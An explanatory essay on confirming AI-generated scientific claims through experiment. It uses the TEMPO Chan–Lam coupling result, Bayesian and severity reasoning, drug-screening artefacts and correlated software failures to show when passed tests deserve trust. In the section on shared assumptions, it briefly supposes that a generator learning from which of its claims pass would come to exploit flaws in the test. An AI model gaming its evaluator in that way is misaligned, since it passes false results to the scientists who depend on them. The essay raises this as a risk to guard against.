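# Experimental Confirmation of Machine-Generated Scientific Claims That No Expert Can Explain

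## What is confirmed when an unexplained result passes a test

Machine systems now propose scientific claims that can be tested by physical experiment. They may propose, for example, that heating certain powders will produce a certain crystal, or that an additive will raise the yield of a chemical reaction. A laboratory, increasingly a robotic one, then mixes the materials and measures the result. If the measurement agrees with the claim, the experiment has confirmed it, meaning that the claim now deserves more belief than before. Researchers who propose a claim usually have some reason to expect it to hold, which their colleagues can examine. When a machine generates the claim, the claim can pass the test without any expert being able to explain why. What such a success establishes depends on exactly what the experiment tested, and a case from medicinal chemistry shows that a single headline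 can combine several claims.

### The TEMPO result

In June 2026 OpenAI and Molecule.one, a chemistry company in San Francisco and Warsaw, announced that a language model and an automated laboratory had improved a reaction that drug chemists find difficult. OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) outlines the project, and *TEMPO Improves Generality and Decreases Oxidative Deboronation in Chan–Lam Couplings*, by Rzymkowski, Zhang and colleagues, describes the chemistry.

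Chan–Lam coupling uses a copper catalyst to bond carbon from a boronic acid to nitrogen from a second molecule. After each round, an oxidant, normally oxygen from the air, returns the copper to its active state. Primary sulfonamides, a group of nitrogen compounds common in medicines, couple poorly because their nitrogen reacts weakly and the boronic acid tends to decompose first. Strambeanu, Leonard and Doyle (2025), with six co-authors, had already studied this version of the reaction at scale and described it as highly substrate-dependent, meaning that its success varies greatly with the pair of starting materials.

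Scientists working with Maria, Molecule.one's chemistry system, used broad prompts to ask whether some general strategy might improve some class of reaction. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI language model, generated thousands of proposals and ranked them. Human chemists read the top-ranked proposals and picked four to test in the laboratory. One of the four was to add mild oxidants to the sulfonamide coupling, including TEMPO, a stable radical that chemists already use with copper to oxidise alcohols.

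Stan Jastrzębski, who led the project on Molecule.one's side, writes in *The future of autonomous science may be both human-like and machine-like* that the system at first gave TEMPO little chance of improving the yield. It treated the compound as a "mechanistic probe", something to add in order to learn how the reaction works. OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Production of the OAI-M1-03 Research Proposal*, an edited summary of the model's reasoning, likewise describes TEMPO as "an uncertain mechanistic probe, not an assumed promoter". The plan at the end of the second of the summary's three phases lists six oxidants but not TEMPO, which returns in the third phase. Jastrzębski thinks that with fewer experiments available, the model would probably have given TEMPO a low priority and nobody would have found the effect.

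Other accounts are tidier. In *OpenAI and Molecule.one report a near-autonomous AI chemist* (Buntz, 2026), Piotr Byrski, Molecule.one's chief executive, said that GPT-5.4 had hypothesized that TEMPO-like oxidants would help. The preprint, which people wrote after the experiments, introduces TEMPO as a "promising candidate" and gives chemical reasons. Those reasons may be good, but someone who read only the preprint would not learn how low the expectations had been.

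Maria's laboratory ran 10,080 reactions, each in less than 30 microlitres of liquid, in two cycles. The first cycle crossed 12 sulfonamides with 8 boronic acids and ran each of the 96 pairs under 53 sets of conditions covering ten oxidants. With one copper atom for every ten sulfonamide molecules, the mean estimated yield was 12.2% with no added oxidant and 19.6% with TEMPO. Most of the other oxidants lowered the yield or made no significant difference. The second cycle ran 96 pairs under 52 further sets of conditions, varying the dose of TEMPO, the copper, the temperature and several other factors. The best conditions used two molecules of TEMPO for each molecule of sulfonamide and gave a mean yield of 25.2%, compared with 16.6% without TEMPO. The share of reactions above 30% yield rose from 15.6% to 37.5%.

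Chemists then repeated 14 pairs by hand at a larger scale. TEMPO gave more product in 11, and more than twice as much in eight. OpenAI says the research still needs work on the reaction's mechanism, the range of usable starting materials, and replication by independent laboratories.

People were involved in most of this. They wrote the prompts, steered the model between phases (once by asking it to keep the starting materials fixed and look for new conditions, once by asking it to polish details), and chose which proposals to test. Their largest correction to the experimental plan was to remove a solvent, DMSO, that might have reacted with the stronger oxidants. They also helped prepare reagents, did the manual repeats and wrote the paper. Maria turned the plan into laboratory instructions and ran and analysed the reactions, and GPT-5.4 went over the data again and proposed the second cycle.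 OpenAI calls the arrangement "near-autonomous", which seems fair, though "autonomous" alone would overstate it.

### Four claims inside one result

"TEMPO improves Chan–Lam coupling" is a convenient summary. It also runs together four claims that need different evidence.

An *outcome claim* states that a particular measurement came out a particular way under stated conditions. In this case, the claim is that the mean estimated yield in these plates, with these 96 pairs, was higher with TEMPO than without. The evidence for this is good. The 5,088 reactions of the first cycle are exactly 53 conditions times 96 pairs, which leaves one reaction for each pair under each condition, so no individual yield was replicated in that cycle. But the averages run over 96 pairs, and the effect recurred in the second cycle, which included a control that differed from the best condition only in lacking TEMPO.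 Yield also rose with the dose of TEMPO. Picking the best of 52 conditions will somewhat overstate its advantage, but the manual repeats help address this. Ten of the 14 used the chosen condition, nine of those ten involved boronic acids that the robots had never handled, and TEMPO helped in eight of the ten. The other four pairs are weaker evidence, since the chemists chose them partly because they had done well with TEMPO in the screen.

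The yields are also estimates. The instrument separates each mixture and records how much light each component absorbs. The software converts that signal into a yield using a quantum-chemical calculation of how strongly the product absorbs light. An error in the calculated value makes the yields wrong, but it multiplies the yields with and without TEMPO in any one pair by the same factor, so it doesn't change which is higher. The share of reactions with yields above 30% is less certain, because the error can move one run in a pair across that threshold but not the other.

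An error that arose only with TEMPO present, such as an impurity whose signal overlapped the product's, would not cancel in this way. The team re-analysed the best condition and its controls with a slower separation, which should separate overlapping signals, and reached the same conclusions. Rzymkowski and colleagues left the methods for predicting absorption and estimating yield out of their supporting information as confidential, and Byrski told Buntz that the company had no current plan to release the raw screening data. Outsiders can therefore repeat the reactions but cannot recompute the 25.2% figure.

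An *identity claim* states that a vial contains the compound named on its label. A yield of the wrong compound is useless, and the robots' analysis only partly guards against this error because it identifies a product largely by its mass, which is the same for two molecules with the same atoms in different arrangements. According to OpenAI's summary of the model's reasoning, the plan accounts for this by flagging starting materials with more than one reactive nitrogen as ambiguous. Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) is sensitive to the arrangement of atoms, and the chemists used it to check the purified products of four pairs. All four were the expected compounds. NMR also provided a second measurement of the yields, which rose from 10% to 33%, 27% to 59% and 36% to 99% for three pairs and fell from 49% to 42% for the fourth.

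For the other products, the identity claim is based on mass and on the background knowledge that this well-studied reaction normally makes this bond. That is probably enough here. Such evidence would be much less convincing for a crystal that nobody had ever made, and most of the argument in materials discovery has been over identity.

A *scope claim* is a claim that an outcome will hold under conditions that nobody has tried yet. Scope claims matter most to chemists who want to use TEMPO, and the published statements about the method's scope differ. Byrski told Buntz that the very broad range of starting materials made the method "immediately usable in discovery". OpenAI says in its list of limitations that the work does not establish that the method carries over to other coupling reactions, other classes of starting material or manufacturing conditions. Rzymkowski and colleagues call the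 conditions effective across several classes, "although strongly substrate-dependent".

The data fit the cautious versions better. In the screen, TEMPO raised the mean yield for 7 of the 8 boronic acids (88%) and 10 of the 12 sulfonamides (83%). In ten manual repeats, it helped all seven electron-poor boronic acids but only one of the other three. In one of the failures, the product signal fell to about a quarter of its value without TEMPO. The rule of thumb that electron-poor boronic acids benefit is therefore usable, and it has passed a small test on new compounds. How widely the rule applies is a guess, and so far only the laboratory that found it has reported on it.

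A *mechanism claim* states that a certain cause or process produces an outcome. For example, Rzymkowski and colleagues propose that TEMPO may work by protecting the boronic acid from oxidation, which would leave more of it to couple. They found that the mean yield of the oxidation by-products fell from 37.3% to 30.2% as the TEMPO dose rose from zero to two equivalents, but they say that confirming the idea will take further mechanistic studies.

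They are right to add it, because coupling and decomposition use up the same limited supply of boronic acid. If TEMPO speeds up the coupling by some other route, such as returning copper to its active state sooner, less boronic acid remains to decompose and the by-products still fall, so both explanations predict the same two measurements.

The experiments did rule out some explanations. Being an oxidant is not enough to explain why TEMPO helps, since other oxidants failed. Its bulky ring is not enough either, because a compound with a similar ring but no radical did markedly worse. 4-hydroxy-TEMPO, a cheaper relative, worked about as well as TEMPO, while 4-oxo-TEMPO, which has a slightly different group at the same position, did not. Another possibility is that the foil-sealed plates ran short of air and TEMPO made up the shortage. The manual repeats count against that, though not decisively,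 since a needle let air into those vials and TEMPO still helped. None of these experiments tested one mechanism against another. OpenAI's summary of the reasoning had already noted that TEMPO can act on radicals, on the copper directly or on the transfer of electrons, and that no single by-product would settle which.

The experiments strongly supported the outcome claim. They supported the identity claim firmly for four products and less firmly for the rest. They also supported the scope claim within a family of similar compounds. No experiment has yet tested a mechanism claim separately.

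### What counts as an explanation

Philosophers disagree about what explanations are, but a working definition is enough for judging machine results. An *explanation* is an account that lets someone say what would change the result, and why. A person *understands* a result when they can apply such an account to a case nobody has tried.

The definition needs both the "what" and the "why". Readers of the TEMPO tables already have the "what" within the range of the experiments, since they can list several things that change the result, such as leaving TEMPO out, halving the dose or switching to a different boronic acid. Without the "why", they have little basis for predicting results outside that range. Suppose a chemist plans to use a large excess of boronic acid. If TEMPO works by protecting the boronic acid, most of its benefit should disappear, since there is plenty to spare. If it works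 by reviving the copper, the benefit should largely remain. The chemist cannot tell from the tables of mean yields which to expect.

A *confirmed but unexplained result* is one whose outcome claim has passed a test, but for which no person has a tested mechanism claim. The TEMPO result met this definition when it was published. It is a mild example because chemists have plausible ideas about the cause, and an early study by Patrick Lam, one of the two chemists the reaction is named after, had found that TEMPO occasionally worked better than oxygen as the oxidant. In a harder case, there might be no candidate explanations, or none that a human chemist would have thought of.

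People use "nobody can explain it" loosely, and it helps to keep three situations apart.

Sometimes no one has an explanation. The TEMPO effect belongs here, and the only cure is more research.

Sometimes the reviewer lacks an explanation that other experts have. Someone assessing the TEMPO paper may not know why the reaction needs an oxidant. Copper chemists know that each round of coupling leaves the metal in a spent form, and that an oxidant restores it. The reviewer's training has a gap, which a call to one of these chemists can fill. But a reviewer who cannot follow a result may be unable to tell whether anyone else can.

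Sometimes the machine offers an explanation that nobody has tested, and GPT-5.4 produced many of these. Late in the second phase, its working hypothesis was that air restores the copper too slowly at very low copper levels, so two other mild oxidants, NMO and benzoquinone, should rescue the reaction. In the first screen, benzoquinone cut the yield substantially and NMO left it roughly unchanged. That screen used at least ten times as much copper as the hypothesis assumed, so it does not refute the hypothesis, but it does show that a successful result can depend only loosely on the reasoning that came with it. Jastrzębski himself describes the model's mechanistic reasoning as plausible but "sometimes unclear or simplistic". Under the definition above, a result remains unexplained if the machine's explanation has not been tested, however plausible it is.

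### How an automated laboratory reaches a verdict

An automated laboratory works in a loop. A generator proposes a claim, and software converts it into instructions that specify the wells, the volumes and the order of steps. Robots carry out the synthesis, instruments measure the products, and a program converts the raw signals into quantities such as yields. A rule then converts these quantities into a verdict, which the generator uses to make its next proposal. In the TEMPO project, the liquid-handling robot filled 96-well plates, the plates stayed at 60 °C for 18 hours, and the analysis compared each product with a known amount of caffeine added as a standard. In the first cycle, the team ranked the conditions by the share of reactions with an estimated yield above 30%.

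Some laboratories leave more decisions to the program. Chemistry World's *AI robots work together to perform autonomous synthesis and analysis* describes a system at the University of Liverpool in which mobile robots operate a synthesis machine, a mass spectrometer and an NMR instrument, and an algorithm selects which reactions to repeat, scale up or modify. Team leader Andrew Cooper told the magazine that they combined the two measurements because it is "quite easy to get false negatives or false positives" with only one.

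No stage of the loop requires a mechanism. A result is judged by comparing a number with a threshold, whether or not anyone knows why the number is high or low. UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction*, relaying a TechCrunch report, describes a later project in which Google's Gemini 4 Argon model replaced GPT-5.4. The first 384 experiments failed to remove a nitrogen atom as planned. The automated analysis detected the failure, but chemists ran further checks and found the explanation that got the project moving again, which was that two ingredients present in nearly every run were incompatible. After they had the system replace the offending ingredient and adjust other conditions, 37 of 96 attempts succeeded, and then six of seven in the final format.

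### Why the question arises now

Medicine has long used drugs whose workings nobody understood, but confirmed, unexplained results can now appear faster than before. Molecule.one (2025) reported running 12,000 reactions a week, and more than 200,000 over the preceding year. In Chemistry World's *Robotic chemistry lab joins forces with Google AI*, a developer of the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, said it works 50 to 100 times as fast as a person doing the same work. Other chemists later disputed the A-Lab's claims of new compounds. Planning has also sped up. Maria needed 30 minutes to plan the 384 experiments, according to IT之家's *从提出构想到试验分析，AI 已能自主推进化学发现*, a Chinese news report on the Gemini project.

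Explaining a result has not sped up as much. To find out why TEMPO works, researchers will probably have to follow the reaction over time, look for short-lived copper species and design experiments that distinguish between the candidate mechanisms. A screen that records only the contents of each well after 18 hours does little of this, however many wells it has.

Jastrzębski welcomes the faster pace. He argues that scientists have had to be conservative, picking a handful of plausible ideas to test, because experiments were scarce and expensive, and that cheap experiments let them try hundreds in parallel. TEMPO supports his view, since a more selective programme would probably have skipped it. But testing so many ideas also produces successful results faster than anyone can study them, and some of those results will be mistaken. A backlog had already formed in the project's first three months.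 Of the four proposals tested in the laboratory, OpenAI reported that one was disproven and three succeeded. One of the three had a preprint, with its mechanism still unexplained, and the analysis of the other two was "ongoing".

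## How much a positive result should raise confidence

When successful results arrive faster than anyone can study them, people have to decide how much to trust a success on its own. They can use Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, to calculate how much a passed test should raise their confidence in a claim, even if they don't know why the claim is true.

### Bayes' rule and a thousand claims

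The rule is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A claim with a 5% chance of being true has odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. The rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that the claim is true before the test, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more likely the claim is to pass the test if it is true than if it is false.

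This formula has no term for an explanation, though an explanation can raise the prior odds by giving a good reason to expect the result. If two claims start with the same odds and pass the same test, they end with the same odds, even if experts understand only one of them.

Suppose a generator proposes 1,000 claims, of which 5% are true. A test passes 90% of the true claims and 5% of the false ones (its *false-positive rate*), so the likelihood ratio is 90/5, or 18. Suppose also that a second test is equally good and its errors are fully independent of the first one's.

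| Stage | True claims left | False claims left | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| Passed one test | 45 | 47.5 | 49% |
| Passed both tests | 40.5 | about 2.4 | 94% |

Passing one test raises the odds that a claim is true from 1:19 to 18:19, slightly worse than even odds. Passing a second test multiplies the odds by 18 again, to about 17:1. Requiring a claim to pass both tests also excludes 9.5 of the 50 true claims.

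A 5% false-positive rate means that 5% of false claims pass. More than half of the passes here are false, because the generator produces 19 false claims for every true one. The same arithmetic applies to medical screening. Science News' *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math* gives a calculation by the pharmacologist David Colquhoun in which 5% of a population has a disease and the test is 90% accurate. A positive result is then right only 32% of the time. His calculation matches the example above, except that the false-positive rate is 10% instead of 5%.

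When most proposals are wrong, a laboratory gains much more by rejecting false claims than by detecting the last few true ones. If the first test passed every true claim rather than 90% of them, the share of true claims among those that pass would rise only from 49% to 51%. If its false-positive rate fell to 1% instead, the share would rise to 83%.

The least certain number in the example is the 5% share of claims that are true. If the share were 1%, a claim that passed one test would have a 15% chance of being true, and a claim that passed two would have a 77% chance. If half the claims were true, a claim that passed a single test would have a 95% chance.

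Nobody can look up what share of a new generator's claims are true, but people can estimate it if the laboratory records the claims that fail as well as those that pass. In the example, 92.5 of the 1,000 claims pass the first test. Anyone who knows that figure and the test's two error rates can calculate that 5% of the claims are true. The estimate is sensitive to the false-positive rate. If that rate were 8%, the same number of passes would mean that only 1.5% of the claims were true, and a claim that passed would have a 15% chance of being true instead of 49%.

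Some laboratories keep the necessary records. The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments* describes a system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden that generated 1,933 hypotheses about yeast. Some failed in the laboratory, such as the hypothesis that arginine would rescue the cells from lithium stress, and the system stores both failures and successes. However, the researchers chose which hypotheses to test, so even a complete record of those tests would not show what share of all 1,933 are true.

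### Severity

Some philosophers of statistics think the prior odds are the wrong place to start. Deborah Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, argues that a successful test is evidence for a claim only if the claim agrees with the data and would very probably not have passed so well if it were false. That probability is the *severity* with which the claim has passed. A test that nearly everything passes therefore provides almost no evidence.

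In the example, a false claim fails the first test 95% of the time, so one pass gives a severity of 95%. A false claim has a 0.25% chance of passing both tests, so two passes give a severity of 99.75%. The Bayesian figures were 49% after one pass and 94% after two.

These numbers are compatible because severity, as Mayo defines it, measures how well a test has probed a claim, while the Bayesian figure is the probability that the claim is true. The severity of one pass would still be 95% even if nearly all the generator's claims were false.

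Mayo also objects to how the example obtains its prior. In *TragiComedy hour*, a 2016 post on her blog Error Statistics, she argues that drawing a claim from a pool in which 5% are true does not give that claim a 5% probability of being true. Researchers nearly always know something else about the claim, and they can define the pool in many ways, each with a different percentage. Mayo and Morey, in *A Poor Prognosis for the Diagnostic Screening Critique of Statistical Tests*, conclude that such base rates are irrelevant to evaluating a statistical test.

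She also has a practical worry that judging research by the share of positive results that are true rewards people for playing safe. A generator could score very well by proposing only what any chemist would expect to work. This seems right, and such a generator would probably never have suggested TEMPO.

Still, someone has to decide what to do with the 92 or so claims that pass the first test. If they know only a claim's source and that it passed, they will be wrong about half the time when they rely on it, and a severity of 95% does not reflect that error rate. Error Statistics grants that the screening calculation suits high-throughput work, where the aim is to control the noise across many results. A generator attached to an automated laboratory is close to that situation, so the base rate is the better guide for sorting its output. Severity is more useful once someone has singled out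 a claim and wants to know how hard anyone has tried to refute it.

Severity also depends on how the machine searched. Suppose a machine tests one false claim 20 times, independently, and reports only that it passed. The chance of at least one pass in 20 attempts is 64%, so the severity is 36% instead of 95%. Mayo complains that Bayes factors, which are likelihood ratios used as tests, do not account for this kind of selection. A Bayesian who knows about the 20 attempts can correct for it by using the probability of at least one pass. The likelihood ratio then drops from 18 to about 1.6, and the claim's chance of being true rises only from 5% to 8%. If the laboratory publishes all 20 results, the 19 failures count overwhelmingly against the claim. Under either approach, the reader needs to know about the failed attempts.

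### Why the best result looks better than it is

Selection can also exaggerate the size of a real effect. Every measurement combines a true value with some error. When researchers pick the highest of many measurements, they tend to pick one whose error was large and positive.

Suppose a screen tests 100 reaction conditions that all have a true yield of 20%, and the measurement errors have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The highest reading will be about 32.5% on average, even though the condition that produced it is no better than the others.

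In a real screen the conditions would differ, and part of the winner's lead would be genuine. If both the true values and the errors follow a bell curve, the genuine share of the lead is, on average:

variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of errors)

If the true yields also had a standard deviation of 5 points, half of the winner's apparent lead over the average condition would be real. More precise measurements increase that share. Adding more conditions of the same kind does not change the share, but it increases both the winner's apparent lead and the number of points by which that lead is exaggerated.

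Measuring the winning condition again corrects this exaggeration. The new error played no part in choosing the winner, so it is as likely to be negative as positive. The researchers should report the new value by itself, since averaging it with the original keeps part of the exaggeration. They also need to report every repeat, because picking the best of several would exaggerate the result again.

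Drug screening gives an idea of how often first positive results repeat. *Discovery of small molecule inhibitors that effectively disrupt IQGAP1-Cdc42 interaction* describes a screen of about 78,500 compounds for molecules that stop two proteins from binding. The researchers selected 439 hits, retested them in the same assay (measurement procedure), and confirmed 198, or 45%. Some of the other 241 presumably tested positive the first time by chance. Others may be weak but real inhibitors that the second test missed, so the 55% that failed to repeat is not exactly the share of hits that were false.

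Other assays are much more repeatable. *Inhibitors of the integrase–transportin-SR2 interaction block HIV nuclear import* screened 25,608 compounds and retested the 409 hits in duplicate. The duplicates agreed closely, with a fitted slope of 1.000 and an R² of 0.97, so random error was small. Because systematic errors also repeat, this agreement does not show that the compounds were doing what the researchers hoped.

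### Hits that repeat and are still wrong

A likelihood ratio compares two hypotheses, and both can be wrong. Mayo discusses an example from critics of her view. One white swan refutes the hypothesis that all swans are black, so the likelihood ratio favouring the hypothesis that 90% of swans are white is infinite. But seeing one white swan hardly tests whether that percentage is right.

Similarly, in drug screening, a positive result may be strong evidence that a compound does something, but leave open the possibility that it only disturbs the assay. Many assays detect an effect on a protein through a change in light, so a compound that emits or absorbs light can change the signal without affecting the protein. Other compounds react with many kinds of protein, or clump together and disable whatever protein is nearby.

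To find pan assay interference compounds in a library of 93,212, Baell and Holloway's *New Substructure Filters for Removal of Pan Assay Interference Compounds (PAINS)* (2010) compared the first-round hits from six screening campaigns that used the same detection technology. Most of the library, 73,164 compounds, were hits in none of the campaigns, but 2,062 were hits in at least four and 362 were hits in all six. The campaigns' hit rates ranged from about 0.8% to 16%, so if hits had been independent, the expected number of compounds that were hits in all six would have been far below one. The campaign with the fewest hits had 746, and roughly half of those compounds were also hits in the other five.

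Baell and Holloway then looked for chemical features that the frequent hitters shared, and wrote 480 filters for them. The filters flagged 8.7% of the library but 28% to 81% of the hits, depending on the campaign. The percentages for hits are somewhat inflated because Baell and Holloway used the same campaigns to design the filters. But the filters also flagged 51% of the hits from a collaborator's library.

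A separate group found a smaller excess with a different kind of assay. According to *A Cell-Free Fluorometric High-Throughput Screen for Inhibitors of Rtt109-Catalyzed Histone Acetylation*, PAINS made up 4% of the compounds and 26% of the hits in one screen, and 7% of the compounds and 23% of the hits in a second. Based on the underlying counts, a PAINS compound was about eight times as likely as a non-PAINS compound to be a hit in the first screen, and about four times as likely in the second.

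The main criticism of the filters is that a compound they flag can be a real drug, so none of these percentages is a false-hit rate. In Baell and Holloway's own tables, the filters flag 5% of launched drugs, and 39% of the flagged compounds in their library had not scored in any of the six campaigns. *Essential Medicinal Chemistry of Essential Medicines* identifies 12 essential medicines with PAINS features. A much shorter list of 13 features, which Baell and a colleague published in 2018, still flags all 12.

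The quality of the data also matters. *Monitoring drug promiscuity over time* reports that drugs with PAINS features appeared more than twice as promiscuous (active against more targets) as other drugs in one set of low-confidence measurements, but about equally promiscuous in high-confidence measurements. When a compound is flagged for PAINS features, it is therefore better to run another experiment than to discard it.

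Machine generators may make the problem worse. *Evaluating AI-Generated Molecules for Drug Discovery*, a 2026 review, warns that a model optimised only for predicted activity may propose molecules with these features unless its designers penalise or remove them.

Clumping needs a different check because it depends on the conditions as well as the compound's structure. At high enough concentrations, some compounds form tiny particles, called *aggregates*, that stick to proteins and inhibit them indiscriminately. *Be Aware of Aggregators in the Search for Potential Human ecto-5′-Nucleotidase Inhibitors* describes aggregation as apparently the major source of false positives in drug discovery. A little detergent tends to break the particles up, so a compound that stops working when detergent is present was probably aggregating.

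Many hits that hold up in a repeat of the same test can fail when the conditions change. *Identifying SARS-CoV-2 antiviral compounds by screening for small molecule inhibitors* retested 33 hits against a coronavirus enzyme under the original conditions, and 27 (82%) worked again. A second retest added detergent, which breaks up aggregates of compound that can mimic real inhibition, and only 5 of the 27 kept their strength. Aggregation may not account for all 22 losses, however. The second retest also replaced DNA with RNA and used 20 times as much ATP, the enzyme's fuel, which would make a real inhibitor that competes with ATP look weaker.

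Aggregation doesn't always produce a false positive. *Aggregating Behavior of Phenolic Compounds* reports compounds that aggregate without indiscriminately inhibiting proteins, and suggests that aggregation might sometimes hide a real effect by leaving less of the compound free in solution.

The detergent test is an example of a *counter-screen*, an experiment designed to give different results for a real effect and a particular artefact. Suppose real inhibitors and compounds that disturb the detector both pass the original assay 90% of the time. The likelihood ratio for a pass is then 1, so repeating the assay will not change the relative odds of the two hypotheses. If 90% of real inhibitors but only 10% of the artefacts pass a counter-screen, one pass multiplies the odds in favour of a real inhibitor by nine.

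After confirming their 198 hits, the researchers in the IQGAP1–Cdc42 project ran two counter-screens of this kind to find compounds that interfered with the light signal or with the antibodies that produced it. Someone has to think of an artefact before they can design a test for it. A compound that passes a detergent test may still be fluorescent, and a false claim can pass two tests that share a flaw.

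### The correction to a robot chemist's discoveries

Even when a reaction is real, chemists can be wrong about what it made. In *Controlling an organic synthesis robot with machine learning* (2018), Granda, Donina and colleagues describe a robot they built at the University of Glasgow to search for new reactions among 18 starting chemicals, which give 969 combinations of two or three. The robot mixed the chemicals and recorded the mixture's NMR and infrared spectra. Software then compared these with the combined spectra of the separate ingredients and labelled the mixture "reactive" if they differed enough.

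An expert labelled 72 mixtures to train the software. When the team held out each mixture in turn as a test, the software classified 86% of them correctly, making about ten errors. A single accuracy figure doesn't give a likelihood ratio, because it combines missed reactions with false alarms.

The software labelled a mixture reactive if either spectrum indicated a reaction. This rule is sensible for a search because it misses few reactions, but it makes a positive result weaker evidence. Suppose each spectrum alone had the error rates of the thousand-claim example, and the errors were independent. Accepting either signal would pass 99% of true claims and nearly 10% of false ones, a likelihood ratio of about 10. Requiring both would pass 81% of true claims and 0.25% of false ones, a ratio of 324.

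Chemists, rather than the robot, identified what the reactions had produced. They repeated promising combinations by hand, isolated the products, determined their structures and reported four new reactions. In June 2019 the team published a correction (Granda, Donina and colleagues, 2019, *Author Correction*) because they had misidentified one of the four products, compound 22. They changed the main text, the figure showing the discoveries and the figure showing the suggested mechanisms.

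The robot's "reactive" label could not have revealed this mistake, because the label is equally probable whichever structure the product has. Its likelihood ratio for the structure is therefore 1. The measured mass of compound 22 matches the corrected structure to within three parts per million, but mass alone cannot settle the structure, as was also true of the TEMPO products. X-ray analysis, which shows how the atoms are arranged, confirmed the structure of a different product, compound 21.

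The correction left most of the paper's claims in place. The corrected version still reports that the fourth combination reacts, and now identifies the product as a polycyclic azepine, a molecule of several fused rings that forms when phenylketene reacts with a base called DBU. It still claims four discoveries and ranks all of them among the most unusual 10% compared with about 3.5 million known reactions. The robot's accuracy in predicting which mixtures react did not depend on the structure of compound 22. *Robotic Modules for the Programmable Chemputation of Molecules and Materials* also counts four new reactions, but it is a later review by developers of these robots, so it adds no independent check.

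## How a test comes to share the generator's assumptions

Repeating the Glasgow robot's test would not have exposed the wrong structure of compound 22. In the thousand-claim example, the two tests' errors were independent, which ruled out this kind of failure. But a test often relies on the same assumptions as the machine that proposed the claim, and a false claim can then pass repeatedly.

### What independence means

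An *independent test* is no more likely to pass the generator's false claims than other false claims. Suppose a laboratory checks its test on reactions that chemists already know don't work, and 5% of them pass. If the test is independent, no more than about 5% of the generator's false claims will pass either. But the generator may tend to make the kinds of false claims that the test fails to catch. If 20% of its false claims passed, the laboratory's 5% would be correct for the known failures but too low for the generator's claims, and a claim that passed once would have a 19% chance of being true instead of 49%.

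The usual cause is a *shared assumption*, meaning a belief, dataset or simplification that both the generator and the test use. An error in it can make both wrong.

A physical experiment can also share the generator's assumptions, because its results have to be measured and interpreted. It does have a real advantage over a machine that grades its own arguments. As Yang, Yin and Wu (2026) point out in *Discovery Foundation Models*, a proposal for AI systems that choose and revise their own research questions, experimental evidence comes from a world the model cannot rewrite after seeing the result. In the TEMPO project, the light each mixture absorbed did not depend on what GPT-5.4 had expected. But people and software decided to measure the mixtures after 18 hours, to treat a component with the right mass as the product, to convert its signal into a yield using a calculated absorption strength,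 and to count yields above 30% as successes. An error in any of these decisions can match an error in the claim.

Yang and colleagues accept this limit. They write that a search cannot recover a property that its evaluator does not assess, and that collecting more samples does not separate two mechanisms that produce the same reading. Their argument is conceptual, so it does not show how often the problem occurs.

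The test can also influence what the generator proposes. According to Jastrzębski, GPT-5.4 took account of what the laboratory could dispense and measure, and dropped ideas whose results looked hard to interpret. This is sensible when experiments cost money, but it also fits the proposals to the instruments, including their errors. A generator that learns from which of its claims pass would fit the test even more closely. It can't distinguish claims that pass because they are true from claims that pass because the test is flawed, so it would propose more claims that exploit the flaw.

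### What a shared flaw does to the arithmetic

Suppose that a share *s* of false claims always pass because of a shared flaw, and that each of the other false claims passes any one test with probability *f*, independently each time. The probability that a false claim passes *n* tests is then:

P(pass *n* tests | false) = *s* + (1 − *s*)*f*ⁿ

The second term shrinks quickly as *n* grows. The first does not change, so no amount of repetition can bring the probability below *s*.

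In the thousand-claim example (50 true, 950 false), let *s* be 3%. To keep the overall false-positive rate at 5%, *f* must be about 2.1%, since 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.021 is about 0.05. The table compares fully independent errors with a shared flaw when a claim must pass every test.

| Tests passed | True claims left | False claims left, independent errors | Share true | False claims left, shared flaw | Share true |
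|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 45 | 47.5 | 49% | 47.5 | 49% |
| Two | 40.5 | 2.4 | 94% | 28.9 | 58% |
| Three | 36.5 | 0.1 | 99.7% | 28.5 | 56% |
| Five | 29.5 | almost none | over 99.9% | 28.5 | 51% |

After one test, the share of surviving claims that are true is the same with or without the shared flaw. After two, it is 58% with the flaw and 94% without it. With the flaw, a third test slightly lowers the share, because it rejects a few more true claims and can detect almost none of the remaining false ones. Even if the test never rejected a true claim, repeating it endlessly would raise the share only to 64%.

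The laboratory would probably not notice the shared flaw. With it, 75% of the claims that passed the first test would also pass the second, compared with 46% if the errors were independent, so someone who judged laboratories by how often their results repeat would prefer the flawed one.

The 3% is only an illustration. In a real laboratory, *s* is hard to measure because the people running the test share the assumption too. The generator can also increase *s* by learning from the claims that pass. If 10% of its false claims came to exploit the flaw, only about 30% of the claims that passed two tests would be true.

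### Independent authors can make the same mistakes

To keep a test from sharing the generator's assumptions, different people or machines could build the two. Software engineers tried a similar approach decades ago to protect critical programs. Several teams wrote the same program separately, and the computer ran every version and took a majority vote. The method works best if the versions fail independently.

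John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked separately but from the same specification, and each version had to pass 200 random test cases before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a reference program.

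Most of the versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average version failed on about 7 inputs in 10,000. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. If the versions had failed independently, each at its own rate, there would have been only about 126 inputs on which two or more failed. Some of the joint failures came from the same mistake in reasoning. For example, several programmers had assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is not true when the computer compares numbers to limited precision.

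Programmers don't need to copy each other for this to happen. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had shown in 1985 that it is enough for some inputs to be harder than others. If each input has its own chance of defeating a randomly chosen program, then:

P(two programs both fail) = (average failure rate)² + variance of the failure rate across inputs

Suppose 1% of inputs cause half of all programs to fail and the rest cause no failures. The average failure rate is 0.5%, so if programs failed independently, two of them would fail together on 0.0025% of inputs. They actually fail together on 0.25%, a hundred times as many.

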